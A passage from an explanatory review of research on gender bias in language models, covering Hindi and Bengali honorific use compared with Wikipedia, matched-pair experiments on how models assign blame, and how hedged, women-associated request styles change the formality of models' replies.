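Mukherjee and colleagues asked two native speakers of each language to check 100 articles. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 93 percent of the Hindi articles and 85 percent of the Bengali ones. Because most articles use honorifics, labels would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 in Hindi but only 0.47 in Bengali, while the kappa between the human annotators was 0.97 in Hindi and 0.89 in Bengali.

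Rough counts for the Bengali check can be worked out from the published accuracy figures. About 90 of the 100 articles used honorifics, and GPT-4o wrongly labelled about 14 of those non-honorific. It correctly gave that label to about eight articles. So more than half of its roughly 22 non-honorific labels were wrong, compared with about one in four or five in Hindi.

Bengali spelling may be partly responsible. *Tār* and the honorific *tā̃r* both mean "his" or "her" and differ by a small nasal mark. According to the instructions given to the human annotators, writers use the two interchangeably.

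These errors make the small Bengali gender gap very uncertain. GPT-4o could have produced it just by missing honorifics slightly more often in articles about women. The Hindi gap is probably real, because it is much larger and the Hindi labels are better, but its cause is unknown.

### Did the models follow Wikipedia?

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so Mukherjee and colleagues expected models to reproduce its patterns. They tested GPT-4o, four smaller general models and Krutrim-2, a model built for Indian languages. Each model received a description of a Wikipedia subject's features, for example a famous, living, adult woman from the modern era. It then wrote a paragraph in Hindi or Bengali about the named person, or about an invented character with the same features. In two further tasks, the model wrote the paragraph in English, which has no such honorifics, and then translated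 it. The researchers ran each prompt five times and used the majority result. They give the number of subjects as 1,000 in some places and 10,000 in others.

GPT-4o's coefficients for named people in Hindi were −0.31 for men and −0.07 for women. Subtracting the men's coefficient from the women's gives a gender gap of +0.24, in favour of women. The tables below show this difference for every model and task. A negative difference means men were more likely to receive honorifics, as on Wikipedia.

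| Hindi (Wikipedia: −0.79) | Write, named | Write, invented | Translate, named | Translate, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.24 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Gemma | −0.61 | −0.14 | +0.72 | +0.30 |
| Krutrim-2 | +2.10 | −0.33 | +0.70 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.39 | – | +0.51 | −0.02 |
| Mistral | −0.23 | +0.51 | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.39 | −0.13 | −1.10 | +0.51 |

| Bengali (Wikipedia: −0.19) | Write, named | Write, invented | Translate, named | Translate, unnamed |
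|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.68 | +0.28 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Gemma | −0.40 | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Krutrim-2 | +0.42 | +1.46 | +0.28 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.76 | – | +0.59 | +0.23 |
| Mistral | −0.38 | −0.40 | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.73 | +0.43 | −0.34 | +0.16 |

In Hindi, GPT-4o almost eliminated the Wikipedia gap in three tasks and slightly reversed it in the fourth. Qwen 2.5 widened the gap for named people but showed almost none for invented ones. Krutrim-2 strongly favoured women when it wrote about named people. In Bengali, 17 of the 23 results favour women, reversing the small gap on Wikipedia.

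Qwen 2.5's results suggest that names matter. When a model recognises a real person, it can draw on what it has learned about her career and reputation, which brings back the problem of comparing politicians with actors. Most of that knowledge doesn't apply in the task with invented characters, where the five models with results had Hindi gaps between −0.33 and +0.51, all smaller than Wikipedia's. But the invented men and women still differed in more than gender, because their ages, eras and other features came from real men and women. Giving the model each description twice, once as a woman and once as a man, would have produced true matched pairs.

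Some of the most striking numbers may be due to chance, and the tables give no margins of error. Krutrim-2 used honorifics in 99.4 percent of its Bengali paragraphs about invented characters, so its gap of +1.46 depends on about six non-honorific paragraphs in every thousand. Llama 3.1 used honorifics in all of its Bengali paragraphs in that task, which left no variation to analyse. GPT-4o labelled the paragraphs, so its weakness in recognising Bengali honorifics affects these results too.

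The task often mattered more than gender. GPT-4o used honorifics in 85 to 89 percent of the Bengali paragraphs it wrote directly, but in only 48 or 49 percent of its translations from English. A Bengali reader would notice this loss of respect whether the paragraph was about a woman or a man.

### What a corpus can measure

Comparing a model's output with a corpus, or large collection of texts, can help show whether the model copies what people have written. Wikipedia is useful here because its editing policies do not cover when to use honorifics, so the patterns reflect the editors' own habits. On this evidence, the models did not simply copy the gender pattern of Hindi or Bengali Wikipedia.

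Whether the models follow Hindi or Bengali custom depends on which corpus they are compared with. Mukherjee and colleagues found in a pilot study that newspapers use honorifics for almost everyone. On social media, they note, cricket fans who normally honour a player may drop the honorific when his team loses. A model with no gender gap would match the newspapers better than Wikipedia. Japanese and Korean Wikipedia cannot be used for this comparison because the researchers found that their articles mostly use neutral forms.

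Usage in a corpus may also be unfair. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the gender gap in honorifics on Hindi Wikipedia reflects a bias in society, but they also treat the models' departures from Wikipedia as shortfalls in cultural alignment. For gender, these judgements conflict. If Hindi editors wrongly deny women respect, GPT-4o's near-zero gap is an improvement. If the women on Wikipedia receive fewer honorifics only because more of them are young or work in less revered professions, a near-zero gap between women and men of similar age and profession may be right. GPT-4o would be failing to follow custom only if Hindi speakers treat women and men of equal standing differently, and even then some speakers might want the custom to change.

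The researchers also asked the native speakers which forms they would use in a similar article. They chose honorifics for 81 percent of the Hindi subjects and 91 percent of the Bengali ones, slightly more often than Wikipedia's editors did. Two speakers per language and 100 subjects are too few to estimate a gender gap. The two Bengali speakers also disagreed fairly often (kappa = 0.60), so even an ideal model could not always satisfy both.

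As in the taarof benchmark, overall percentages can hide a gender gap. When GPT-4o wrote about invented characters in Hindi, it used honorifics 80.8 percent of the time, close to Wikipedia's 77.9 percent. But its gender gap was almost zero, while Wikipedia's was large.

Customs also change faster than collections of text. *Fluttering Semi-honorifics* (2026) describes how young Koreans who are close but not yet intimate switch between polite and familiar endings within a conversation. Younger men often do this with older women to sound confident and affectionate while staying polite. A model trained on older or more formal writing might remove the flirtation by correcting such a message to the polite *haeyo* style throughout.

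## Whose gender matters: matched pairs in judgments of blame

The taarof experiment used 110 pairs and models from 2024, and its averages do not separate the actor's gender from the recipient's. Researchers have since used matched pairs in much larger experiments on how models assign blame. Most of the models tested are newer, and one experiment varies the two people's genders independently. None of the experiments tests politeness, and nearly all the conflicts are described in English, so the results are not direct evidence about Iranian customs. But they can show whether models are generally more considerate towards women, and that tendency might also produce a gap in taarof.

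### Adding gender last

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang et al., 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 matched pairs in which people describe something bad they have done and a model responds. In the intimate track, the narrators mistreat their partners, for example by controlling a partner's money. In the public track, they mistreat colleagues or strangers, for example by taking credit for a colleague's work.

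The researchers kept gender out of the stories until the last step. Language models first drafted each conflict between an "aggressor" and a "victim" without words that revealed gender. A different model then checked the draft for hidden gender cues, realism and severity. Drafts that passed became first-person posts with the aggressor as narrator, and experts removed any that still hinted at gender. A fixed rule then produced two versions of each remaining post, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man".

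Both versions therefore name a gender, unlike the taarof pairs, which contrast "CEO" with "female CEO". Neither version is adapted from the other. The drawback is that some of the stories are strange. In one, a couple trains for bird-imitation contests, and the narrator secretly listens to the partner's practice recordings.

Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered every prompt once. Gemini 3 Pro then acted as the model judge, measuring the tone of each reply and recording whether it put the full blame on the narrator. On average, the models were harsher on men in both tracks:

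| Men's result minus women's | Intimate track | Public track |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fully blame the narrator | +23 points | +6 points |
| Share of the reply spent correcting the narrator | +14 points | +9 points |
| Share of the reply spent on empathy for the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |
| Punitive expressions per reply | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Severity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

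All ten models assigned full blame to men more often than to women in both tracks. In the intimate track, the gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi-2.5, which blamed nearly everyone, to 37 points for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Some of the public gaps, such as GPT-5.4's 2.6 points, are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers' significance tests do not cover full blame.

In one public story, a lorry driver blocking a cliff road pretends to have shaking hands so that another driver will reverse. Kimi-2.5 called this "a masterclass in de-escalation under pressure" when the narrator was a woman, but wrote that "the manipulation is a problem" when the narrator was a man. These are single replies chosen for publication, so they illustrate the gap but don't measure it.

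The judge had access to the narrator's gender, as in the taarof benchmark, so its judgments could have been biased. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gap went in the same direction in 97.5 percent of 120 comparisons, but GPT-5.4 also had access to the gender. Three human annotators provided a better check by comparing 200 pairs of replies without being told the narrator's gender. The model judge agreed with the human majority 78 percent of the time on which reply assigned more blame.

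More capable models did not have smaller gaps. Among the Qwen3 models, the intimate gap in full blame was 3 points for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and 26 points for one with 8 billion. Training after the initial learning from text also seems to matter. A 4-billion-parameter model had a gap of 7.5 points before that training, compared with 26 points for a version trained to follow instructions and 38 for one trained to reason at length. In the public track, however, the reasoning version had a smaller gap than the instruction-following one.

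### When a pair changes two people

In the intimate pairs, changing the narrator's gender also changes the partner's. The male narrator has a girlfriend and the female narrator has a boyfriend, so each pair compares a man who wrongs a woman with a woman who wrongs a man. This keeps every couple heterosexual, but the 23-point gap could arise because models judge men more harshly, judge harm to women more harshly, or both.

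Public pairs change only the narrator's gender, and the gap falls to 6 points. The other 17 points may not be due entirely to the victim's gender, because the tracks also differ in the kind of story they use. A quarrel between partners gives a model more opportunity to discuss insecurity and repairing the relationship than a dispute over a parking space does.

Models may also assign a gender to a character when the story leaves it out. In one public story, the narrator confronts "this person" for apparently filming people in a park. Doubao wrote about "his camera roll" when the narrator was a woman, but kept to "this person" when the narrator was a man. Although the prompts differed only in the narrator's gender, Doubao was in effect responding to a woman confronting a man in one case and a man confronting someone of unspecified gender in the other.

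### Four versions of every conflict

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the narrator's gender from that of the counterpart, the person the narrator was in conflict with. The effect in the title is a well-known finding in psychology that people tend to judge women more favourably than men. The researchers used 11,270 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the narrator was at fault. Each post had one main counterpart, and at least 70 percent of voters had agreed on the verdict.

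GPT-4o rewrote every post in all four combinations of narrator and counterpart gender. Four other models then decided whether the narrator was at fault. The percentages of narrators they blamed were:

| Narrator and counterpart | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, man | 14 | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Man, woman | 23 | 11 | 30 | 6 |
| Woman, man | 13 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
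| Woman, woman | 21 | 10 | 29 | 5 |

For GPT-5 mini, changing the narrator from a man to a woman lowered the figure by only a point or two. Making the same change to the counterpart raised it by 8 or 9 points, even though the models were not judging the counterpart.

An intimate pair in GAMA-Bench compares the two middle rows. GPT-5 mini's rates in those rows differ by about 10 points, and the narrator's gender accounts for less than 2 of them. If the models tested on GAMA-Bench behave similarly, most of their intimate gap comes from the victim being a woman, and the paper's title, *Harsher on Male?*, is somewhat misleading.

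Sharma and colleagues estimated both effects together with a logistic regression:

log odds of blame = β₀ + β₁ × (female narrator) + β₂ × (female counterpart) + β₃ × (both female) + *u*

The odds are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame. Each bracket equals 1 when the description is true and 0 otherwise, and *u* accounts for some conflicts attracting blame whatever the genders. A female narrator reduced the odds of blame by 9 percent (Qwen-32B) to 52 percent (Llama). A female counterpart multiplied the odds by 2.7 (Qwen-32B) to 9.2 (GPT-5 mini).

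The rise from 14 to 23 percent multiplies the overall odds by only about 1.8, whereas the regression gives a ninefold increase because it describes the odds within a single conflict. In most conflicts, GPT-5 mini is so unlikely to blame the narrator that multiplying the odds by nine leaves the verdict unchanged, so the counterpart's gender mainly affects borderline cases.

The last coefficient, β₃, was small and not significant for any model. A female counterpart therefore raised the odds of blame by a similar factor whether the narrator was a man or a woman. If models were simply stricter about conduct between men and women, a female counterpart would have increased blame for men and reduced it for women.

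### How many verdicts changed

When one person's gender was changed, 5.2 to 19.1 percent of verdicts differed, depending on the model. Much of this variation is probably chance. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini the same text five times, 90 to 93 percent of its verdicts matched the most common one. That implies two runs on identical text would disagree roughly 10 to 20 percent of the time, and the model's verdicts differed in only 10.7 percent of comparisons where a gender was changed.

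The evidence for a gender effect is the direction of the changes. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 changes favoured women and 1,326 favoured men. The difference, 4.8 percent of all comparisons, is a better measure of gender's effect than the total number of changes. For the other models it was between 1.7 and 5.2 percent. McNemar's test, applied separately to each kind of gender change, found that significantly more changes favoured women than men in every model.

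These averages combine the effects of the narrator's gender and the counterpart's. The net effect of the counterpart's gender alone was 2.6 to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and the net effect of the narrator's was 0.9 to 1.6 percent.

Some of the changed verdicts were improvements, at least by the forum's standard, because the models were generally too lenient. The forum had blamed the narrator in 44 percent of the posts where a female counterpart led Llama to do the same, compared with 17 percent of the posts where Llama's verdict never changed. In that 44 percent, Llama's verdict with a male counterpart was the mistaken one. The taarof results raise the same difficulty, since the models' replies to women were more often correct.

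### Checking the rewrites

Rewriting 11,270 real stories is more error-prone than filling in a template. Paid readers checked 100 rewrites, rated them 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence, and found about 97 percent internally consistent. In a closer check of 50 rewrites, all gave the counterpart the intended gender, but only 92 percent gave the narrator the intended gender. These failures would make the effect of the narrator's gender look slightly smaller than it is.

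The narrator's gender is also easier to overlook. In one published example, the narrator complains that a partner leaves dried contact lenses around the house. The narrator's gender appears only once, as "28m" or "28f", while pronouns repeat the partner's gender throughout. This may explain part of the difference between the two effects. A taarof prompt usually mentions the user's gender once, so it is closer to the narrator's case.

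Changing a character's gender sometimes altered other details. If the narrator had a spouse who was not the counterpart, GPT-4o changed the spouse's gender along with the narrator's. It could also transfer a pregnancy from one character to another. When the counterpart was the narrator's partner, changing one gender turned a heterosexual couple into a same-sex couple or the reverse.

To see whether posts about couples explained the result, the researchers repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance. A female counterpart still raised the odds of blame in all four models, but the odds ratios fell to between 2.1 and 4.2. The effect of the narrator's gender remained significant in three models. Romance therefore accounts for only part of the effect of the counterpart's gender.

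The counterpart effect was weaker in conflicts involving friends, significantly so in three of the models. This matters for taarof, which often involves friends, colleagues and strangers. The topic closest to politeness was "manners", with 1,307 posts, and the effect there was not clearly different from the effect in posts on other topics.

### What people on the same forum do

Models might have learned this pattern from people. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, studied more than 33,000 posts from the same forum and found that the odds of blame were about twice as high for male narrators. This could be because men describe worse behaviour, so Betti and colleagues paired posts by men and women that told similar stories.

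Across 699 pairs of stories, readers blamed the men 6 percentage points more often than the women, but the stories in some pairs were not very similar. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the gap was only 3 points in the similar pairs, which was not statistically significant, and 30 points in the others. There were so few similar pairs that the true gap for such stories could plausibly be anywhere from men being blamed 10 points less often to 16 points more often. A gap seemed to remain only for stories about friendship and relationships.

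Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, looked instead at the gender of the person judging. In 126,716 comments, readers were 3.2 points more likely to excuse a narrator of their own gender. This difference rose to 5.4 points when the narrator and the other person in the story were of different genders, and disappeared when they were of the same gender. People seem to favor their own gender in disputes between women and men.

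Women wrote 81 percent of the comments in that sample, so their side-taking could make the forum's verdicts favour women. A model trained on such comments might learn to favour women without learning that the preference depends on who is commenting. This explanation is speculative and does not fit the four-version experiment well, because readers showed no favouritism when narrator and counterpart had the same gender, while the models still blamed a woman who wronged a woman more than a man who wronged a man.

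The largest effect also has no direct human baseline. Betti and colleagues compared narrators, and nobody seems to have shown people the same conflicts with the counterpart's gender changed.

### One question, ten models

The blame experiments found the same direction in every model, but other tests give a less uniform picture. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 50 attempts at each version. Seven models showed a gender gap on at least one form of violence:

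| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Of the other three, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. They treated women and men equally on this question, but answers at the end of the scale can hide a gap. A related model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a gap of 24 points in GAMA-Bench's intimate track.

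Models refused to answer only when the victim was female. Claude Fable 5 refused the question about abusing a woman in 16 of 50 attempts and never refused the other questions. An average that leaves out refusals can therefore understate how differently a model treats the two versions.

Asking a model one question fifty times measures its response to that question precisely, but does not show how it would respond to others. "Abuse a woman" suggests domestic violence in a way that "torture a woman" does not, and the average gap was 2.1 points for abuse and 0.8 for torture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a very large gap for abuse and none for torture, which looks more like a reaction to a particular phrase than a general tendency to protect women.

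Bolzoni and Capraro also asked the models to imagine the writer of childlike sentences, such as one about a favourite doll. Two models attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more often than they attributed feminine ones to boys. Three did the reverse, and five showed no clear difference. A model's gender bias in one task therefore does not reliably predict its bias in another task, or another model's bias in the same task.

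Grammar can also affect these judgments. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 550 sentences, each in 27 versions with different genders and pronouns. The best-performing model was most inclined to answer "fair" when the sentence was about one non-binary person in the third person, and "unfair" when it addressed several men as "you". These versions also differ in number and grammatical person, so the contrast cannot be attributed to gender alone. A gap found for narrators who write "I" may therefore not be the same size in a role-play where the model speaks to "you".

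### Could protectiveness explain the taarof gap?

Many people are more reluctant to see a woman harmed than a man. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, a review of psychological research, describes experiments in which people were less willing to push someone to their death to save others when that person was a woman. It considers several possible causes: evolution, stereotypes, cultural change, and real differences in who commits and suffers harm. *Moral Chivalry*, an article reporting such experiments, links the reluctance to a widespread norm that women should be protected.

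In two of the three studies in *Worth the Risk?*, it was mainly women who were more willing to accept harm to men than to women for a greater benefit. Men showed the same preference when the benefit went to vulnerable people such as children or the sick.

A model that had learned this norm might apply a higher standard to its conduct when it deals with a woman. In taarof, the model's conduct affects the user, who corresponds to the counterpart in a blame story. If a woman offers her lunch, her seat or her money, such a model would be less likely to let her give it up. It would refuse, and the benchmark would mark the refusal as correct.

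Several findings fit this explanation. The counterpart effect is in the expected direction and appears in models from different companies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies about the camp and the bus seat show benevolent sexism, which also fits. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report that Claude did well in scenes about positions, such as who takes a seat, and passed 60.5 percent of them. Courtesy towards women could help there, although the score is not split by gender.

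The tendency persisted when Sharma and colleagues told three models to answer as a person, a man or a woman from each of 19 countries, including Iran. A female counterpart increased blame in every case. The size of the effect was not clearly related to a country's gender equality, although earlier research on people had found a weaker women-are-wonderful effect in more equal societies. This suggests a general tendency that persists whatever the role, rather than one based on information about each country. However, a country name in a prompt represents a culture only crudely, and the conflicts still came from an English-language forum.

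When Sharma and colleagues asked the models to describe the counterparts, the answers only partly supported protectiveness as an explanation. The models rated women as needing more protection than men in the same role, by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. But a higher protection rating was associated with a change of verdict in only two of the four models. Sympathy, harm and the reasonableness of the counterpart's behaviour predicted changes more consistently. A model might therefore side with a woman because it judges her to be right, without judging that she needs protection. The ratings came from separate prompts, so they do not establish what caused the verdicts.

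The idea is also hard to apply to taarof. Protectiveness gives a model a reason to refuse a woman's help, but little reason to be more modest when she praises its handwriting. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report that the model has to start the ritual itself in 44 percent of cases, where there may be no offer to refuse. Kindness towards a woman could also lead a model to accept her dinner invitation gratefully, which would lower its score. Protectiveness does not explain why GPT-4o refused to share a female co-worker's lunch.

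GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku had taarof gaps of about 13 and 14 points, larger than any net counterpart effect in the blame experiment. Something besides protectiveness may have contributed to these gaps. Or the taarof scenes may have been less clear-cut than the blame conflicts, on which at least 70 percent of readers agreed, and so left more room for gender to matter. No model took both tests, so nobody can yet check whether the models most protective in judging blame also have the largest taarof gaps.

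Protectiveness is still a hypothesis, but it can be distinguished from the rule that men should pay, which applies only when the model plays a man. In the blame experiment, a female counterpart mattered about as much for female narrators as for male ones, so a protective model should also perform more taarof towards women when it plays a woman. Running the taarof scenes with all four combinations of gender would test this.

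## When gender is signalled by polite style instead of a label

The taarof and blame experiments state people's gender outright, but few people begin a message to a chatbot with "I am a woman". A model is more likely to infer a user's gender from a name or from how they phrase a request. Linguists have long reported that English-speaking women use more hedges, such as "maybe" and "I think", and more tag questions, such as "isn't it?", than men do. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether these habits change what a model writes.

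### One request in two styles

The researchers took 427 requests for workplace writing from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice. One version used features associated with women: hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and collective words such as "we" and "our". The other was direct and used "I" more than "we". Four models, all now old, answered both versions: GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

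In one pair, the direct version is "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team". The other is "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". The first reply goes straight to a subject line and a formal email. The second offers help and mentions starting with a basic structure before giving a draft. The second user's proposal to work together is enough to explain this difference, without any effect of gender. The researchers also seem to have measured the whole reply, so a chatty opening could lower its formality score even if the two emails were equally formal.

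Some pairs differ in more than style. In both versions of one pair, the user asks for a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. In the women-associated version, the user also wants the letter to be "more engaging" and to bring out "her passion for the water", which reveals that the applicant is a woman. The pronoun was probably deliberate, because GPT-4 was instructed to use more pronouns, including "she" and "herself", in the women-associated versions.

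Human readers judged that 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original task. But they rated the women-associated versions less realistic (3.35 out of 5) than the direct versions (4.33) or real requests (4.37). Any effect may therefore come partly from the oddness of the prompts.

### Plainer replies, but not clearly shorter ones

In emails and job applications, the women-associated versions generally led to plainer and less formal replies. The differences were modest, as these approximate averages for GPT-4 show:

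| Measure | Emails, women-associated | Emails, direct | Job applications, women-associated | Job applications, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |
| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| School grade needed to read it | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |

For job applications, the difference in reading level was less than half a school year, which nobody would notice in a single letter. Results for resignation letters were weaker, partly because there were only 27 letters.

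Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies as shorter, but the evidence for this is weak. The word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference was no longer significant when they repeated the experiment with names.

The repeat added "Sign off as" and a common female or male name to each request. The style effects reappeared, but the names made no significant difference to any measure of complexity. GPT-4's job applications in the women-associated style had a reading level of 13.4 with a woman's name and 13.2 with a man's. In the direct style, both figures were 13.7. But a sign-off is a weak test of names because it gives the model little reason to write the rest of the letter differently.

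Plainer writing is not necessarily worse, and many readers would prefer it. In a small check, GPT-4 judged which author seemed more competent in 105 pairs of replies. It chose the reply to the direct version 25 times and the reply to the women-associated version 11 times, with 67 ties and two unusable answers. This suggests a slight disadvantage for the women-associated style, but GPT-4 was judging its own writing, and only once per pair.

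### Could the models just be mirroring their users?

People tend to adapt their language to whoever they are talking to, and models do the same. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that in WildChat, the source of these requests, models adapted to their users more than users adapted to them. A model may simply answer a casual request casually.

To test whether the replies mirrored the prompts, Van Koevering and Field measured how well a property of the prompt predicted the same property of the reply. The prompt's readability explained 25 percent of the variation in the reply's readability for job applications and 8 percent for emails. They conclude that mirroring is too weak to account for their results.

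That conclusion does not follow, because the effect they want to explain is also small. If two equal groups differ by a third of a standard deviation, group membership explains less than 3 percent of the variation. Mirroring that explains 8 or 25 percent of the variation could easily produce such a difference. A better test would compare the two styles while holding the prompt's readability constant, but their regressions use the prompt's readability as the only predictor.

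Other results suggest that if the models were copying their users' style, they did so selectively. The women-associated prompts had 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers, but the replies were equally polite. Longer prompts tended to get shorter replies. The prompts differed by 15 points in formality, but GPT-4's replies differed by at most 3. The replies did pick up some hedges, averaging 1.5 per email instead of 1.0, but this explained only part of the difference on a few measures.

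### Inside one model

Van Koevering and Field then examined the internal workings of Llama 3.2 3B, which processes text in 28 successive layers, each representing the text as long lists of numbers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a prompt's style from these numbers. It was right 96 percent of the time at the first layer and 99 percent at the fifth. A probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached only 72 percent, also at the fifth layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

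The high score for style is unsurprising, because one version is full of words such as "perhaps". The score shows that the model's numbers contain information about style, but not that the model associates that style with women. In their abstract, the researchers say names and style share the same representational space and suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. But in their detailed analysis, they describe the two as largely separate within the same layer, which makes the proxy explanation less likely.

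Next, they replaced the numbers for a women-associated prompt with those for its direct version, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. The early layers had the largest effect. However, replacing one prompt with almost any other would change the next word, and the researchers don't report a comparison between two paraphrases in the same style.

Finally, the researchers tried to adjust the style directly by adding a fixed pattern of numbers as the model wrote. A moderate push towards the women-associated style made the replies hesitant. An equal push in the other direction broke the formatting, and doubling either push produced nonsense, such as "you" repeated many times. The pattern for style was mixed up with information the model needed to write coherently, so removing it would damage the text.

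Other remedies also have drawbacks. Hiding names would not help, because the names had no effect. Users could have a program rewrite their requests, but they would have to pay for the extra processing. A company could standardise requests automatically, but this might override a tone the user wanted. The researchers would prefer to train models to write for the reader of the document instead of following the style of the request. The steady politeness of the replies suggests models can already do this to some extent.

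### What a matched pair can miss

A test that gave GPT-4 the same request signed by Mary and by James would probably find no gender gap on these measures. A test that compared hedged and direct requests would find a difference, but it would no longer be varying gender alone. Each way of signalling gender brings something else with it:

| Signal | Example | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "I am a woman" | Makes gender unusually conspicuous |
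| Name | "Sign off as Mary" | Suggests age, class or ethnicity |
| Style | "Could we perhaps write an email?" | Politeness, length and sometimes the request itself |

The choice of signal can reverse a result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts in which people asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled gender with names, labels or earlier conversations. In eight of nine combinations of model and topic, at least one signal favoured women while another favoured men. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the rate of "yes" answers for women ranged from 1.1 percent below the rate for men to 1.9 percent above it. These gaps are tiny, but a researcher who used only one signal could have reported a gap in either direction.

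It is unclear whether subtle signals generally matter more than obvious ones. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that highly explicit signals produced the larger biases. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), by contrast, a small Llama model gave stereotyped answers when a prompt hinted at someone's age by mentioning wrinkles, even when the text contradicted the stereotype. Labels can also reveal the purpose of a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models' answers showed different gender patterns when a prompt looked more like a test of gender bias. This could affect the taarof pairs, where "a woman" may be the only information the model has about the user.

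Medical researchers have tested gender and style separately and compared the results with doctors' judgements. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked physicians and five models whether patients needed to see a clinician in person:

| Version of the case | Physicians correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Gender swapped | 91.7% | 89.6% |
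| Gender removed | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| Hedged or anxious tone | 90.7% | 81.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell about twice as far when the patient sounded unsure as when the gender changed. It was slightly lower, at 80.5 percent, when the patient used colourful, emotional language. The tone and gender results are not fully comparable, because the researchers changed the tone only in cases from two of their four sources. But GPT-4o also lost 9.4 points with the unsure tone in a matched comparison limited to cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Removing gender lowered its score about as much as swapping it, so some of the drop probably came from the rewriting. When the researchers gave equal weight to patients who did and did not need care, DeepSeek and Llama lost more accuracy from the gender changes than from the tone changes.

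The doctors' answers matter because hedging can change the meaning of a message. In an earlier version of this experiment, described in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) told a model to "make the patient sound more unsure". A doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who "possibly" has chest pain. Without the doctors' answers, any change in the model's advice would look like an error.

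### Is an effect of hedging a gender effect?

A rule has a disparate impact if it applies equally to everyone but harms one group more than another. A model could have such an effect without working out anyone's gender. If women hedge more than men, and hedging leads to worse replies, women will get worse replies on average. Van Koevering and Field add that habits like hedging are largely unconscious, so users cannot easily avoid the worse replies.

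The harm is clearer in hiring than in email. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models score interview answers that had the same content but differed in hedging. The confident answers averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20 percent lower. The models also recommended rejecting hedged candidates more often.

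But a large penalty for hedging can still produce only a small gap between women and men. In a simple model, the gender gap equals the effect of hedging multiplied by the difference in how often women and men hedge. If hedging a request lowered the reading level of the reply by 0.45 of a school grade, and women hedged 10 percent of their requests and men 5 percent, the average gap would be 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.02 of a grade.

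Real differences in hedging between women and men also seem small. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. In the rewritten email requests, the women-associated versions averaged 9.0 hedges and the direct ones 3.3, a much larger gap. Only about 5 percent of real WildChat requests contain a hedge. The penalty could still matter to women or men who hedge constantly.

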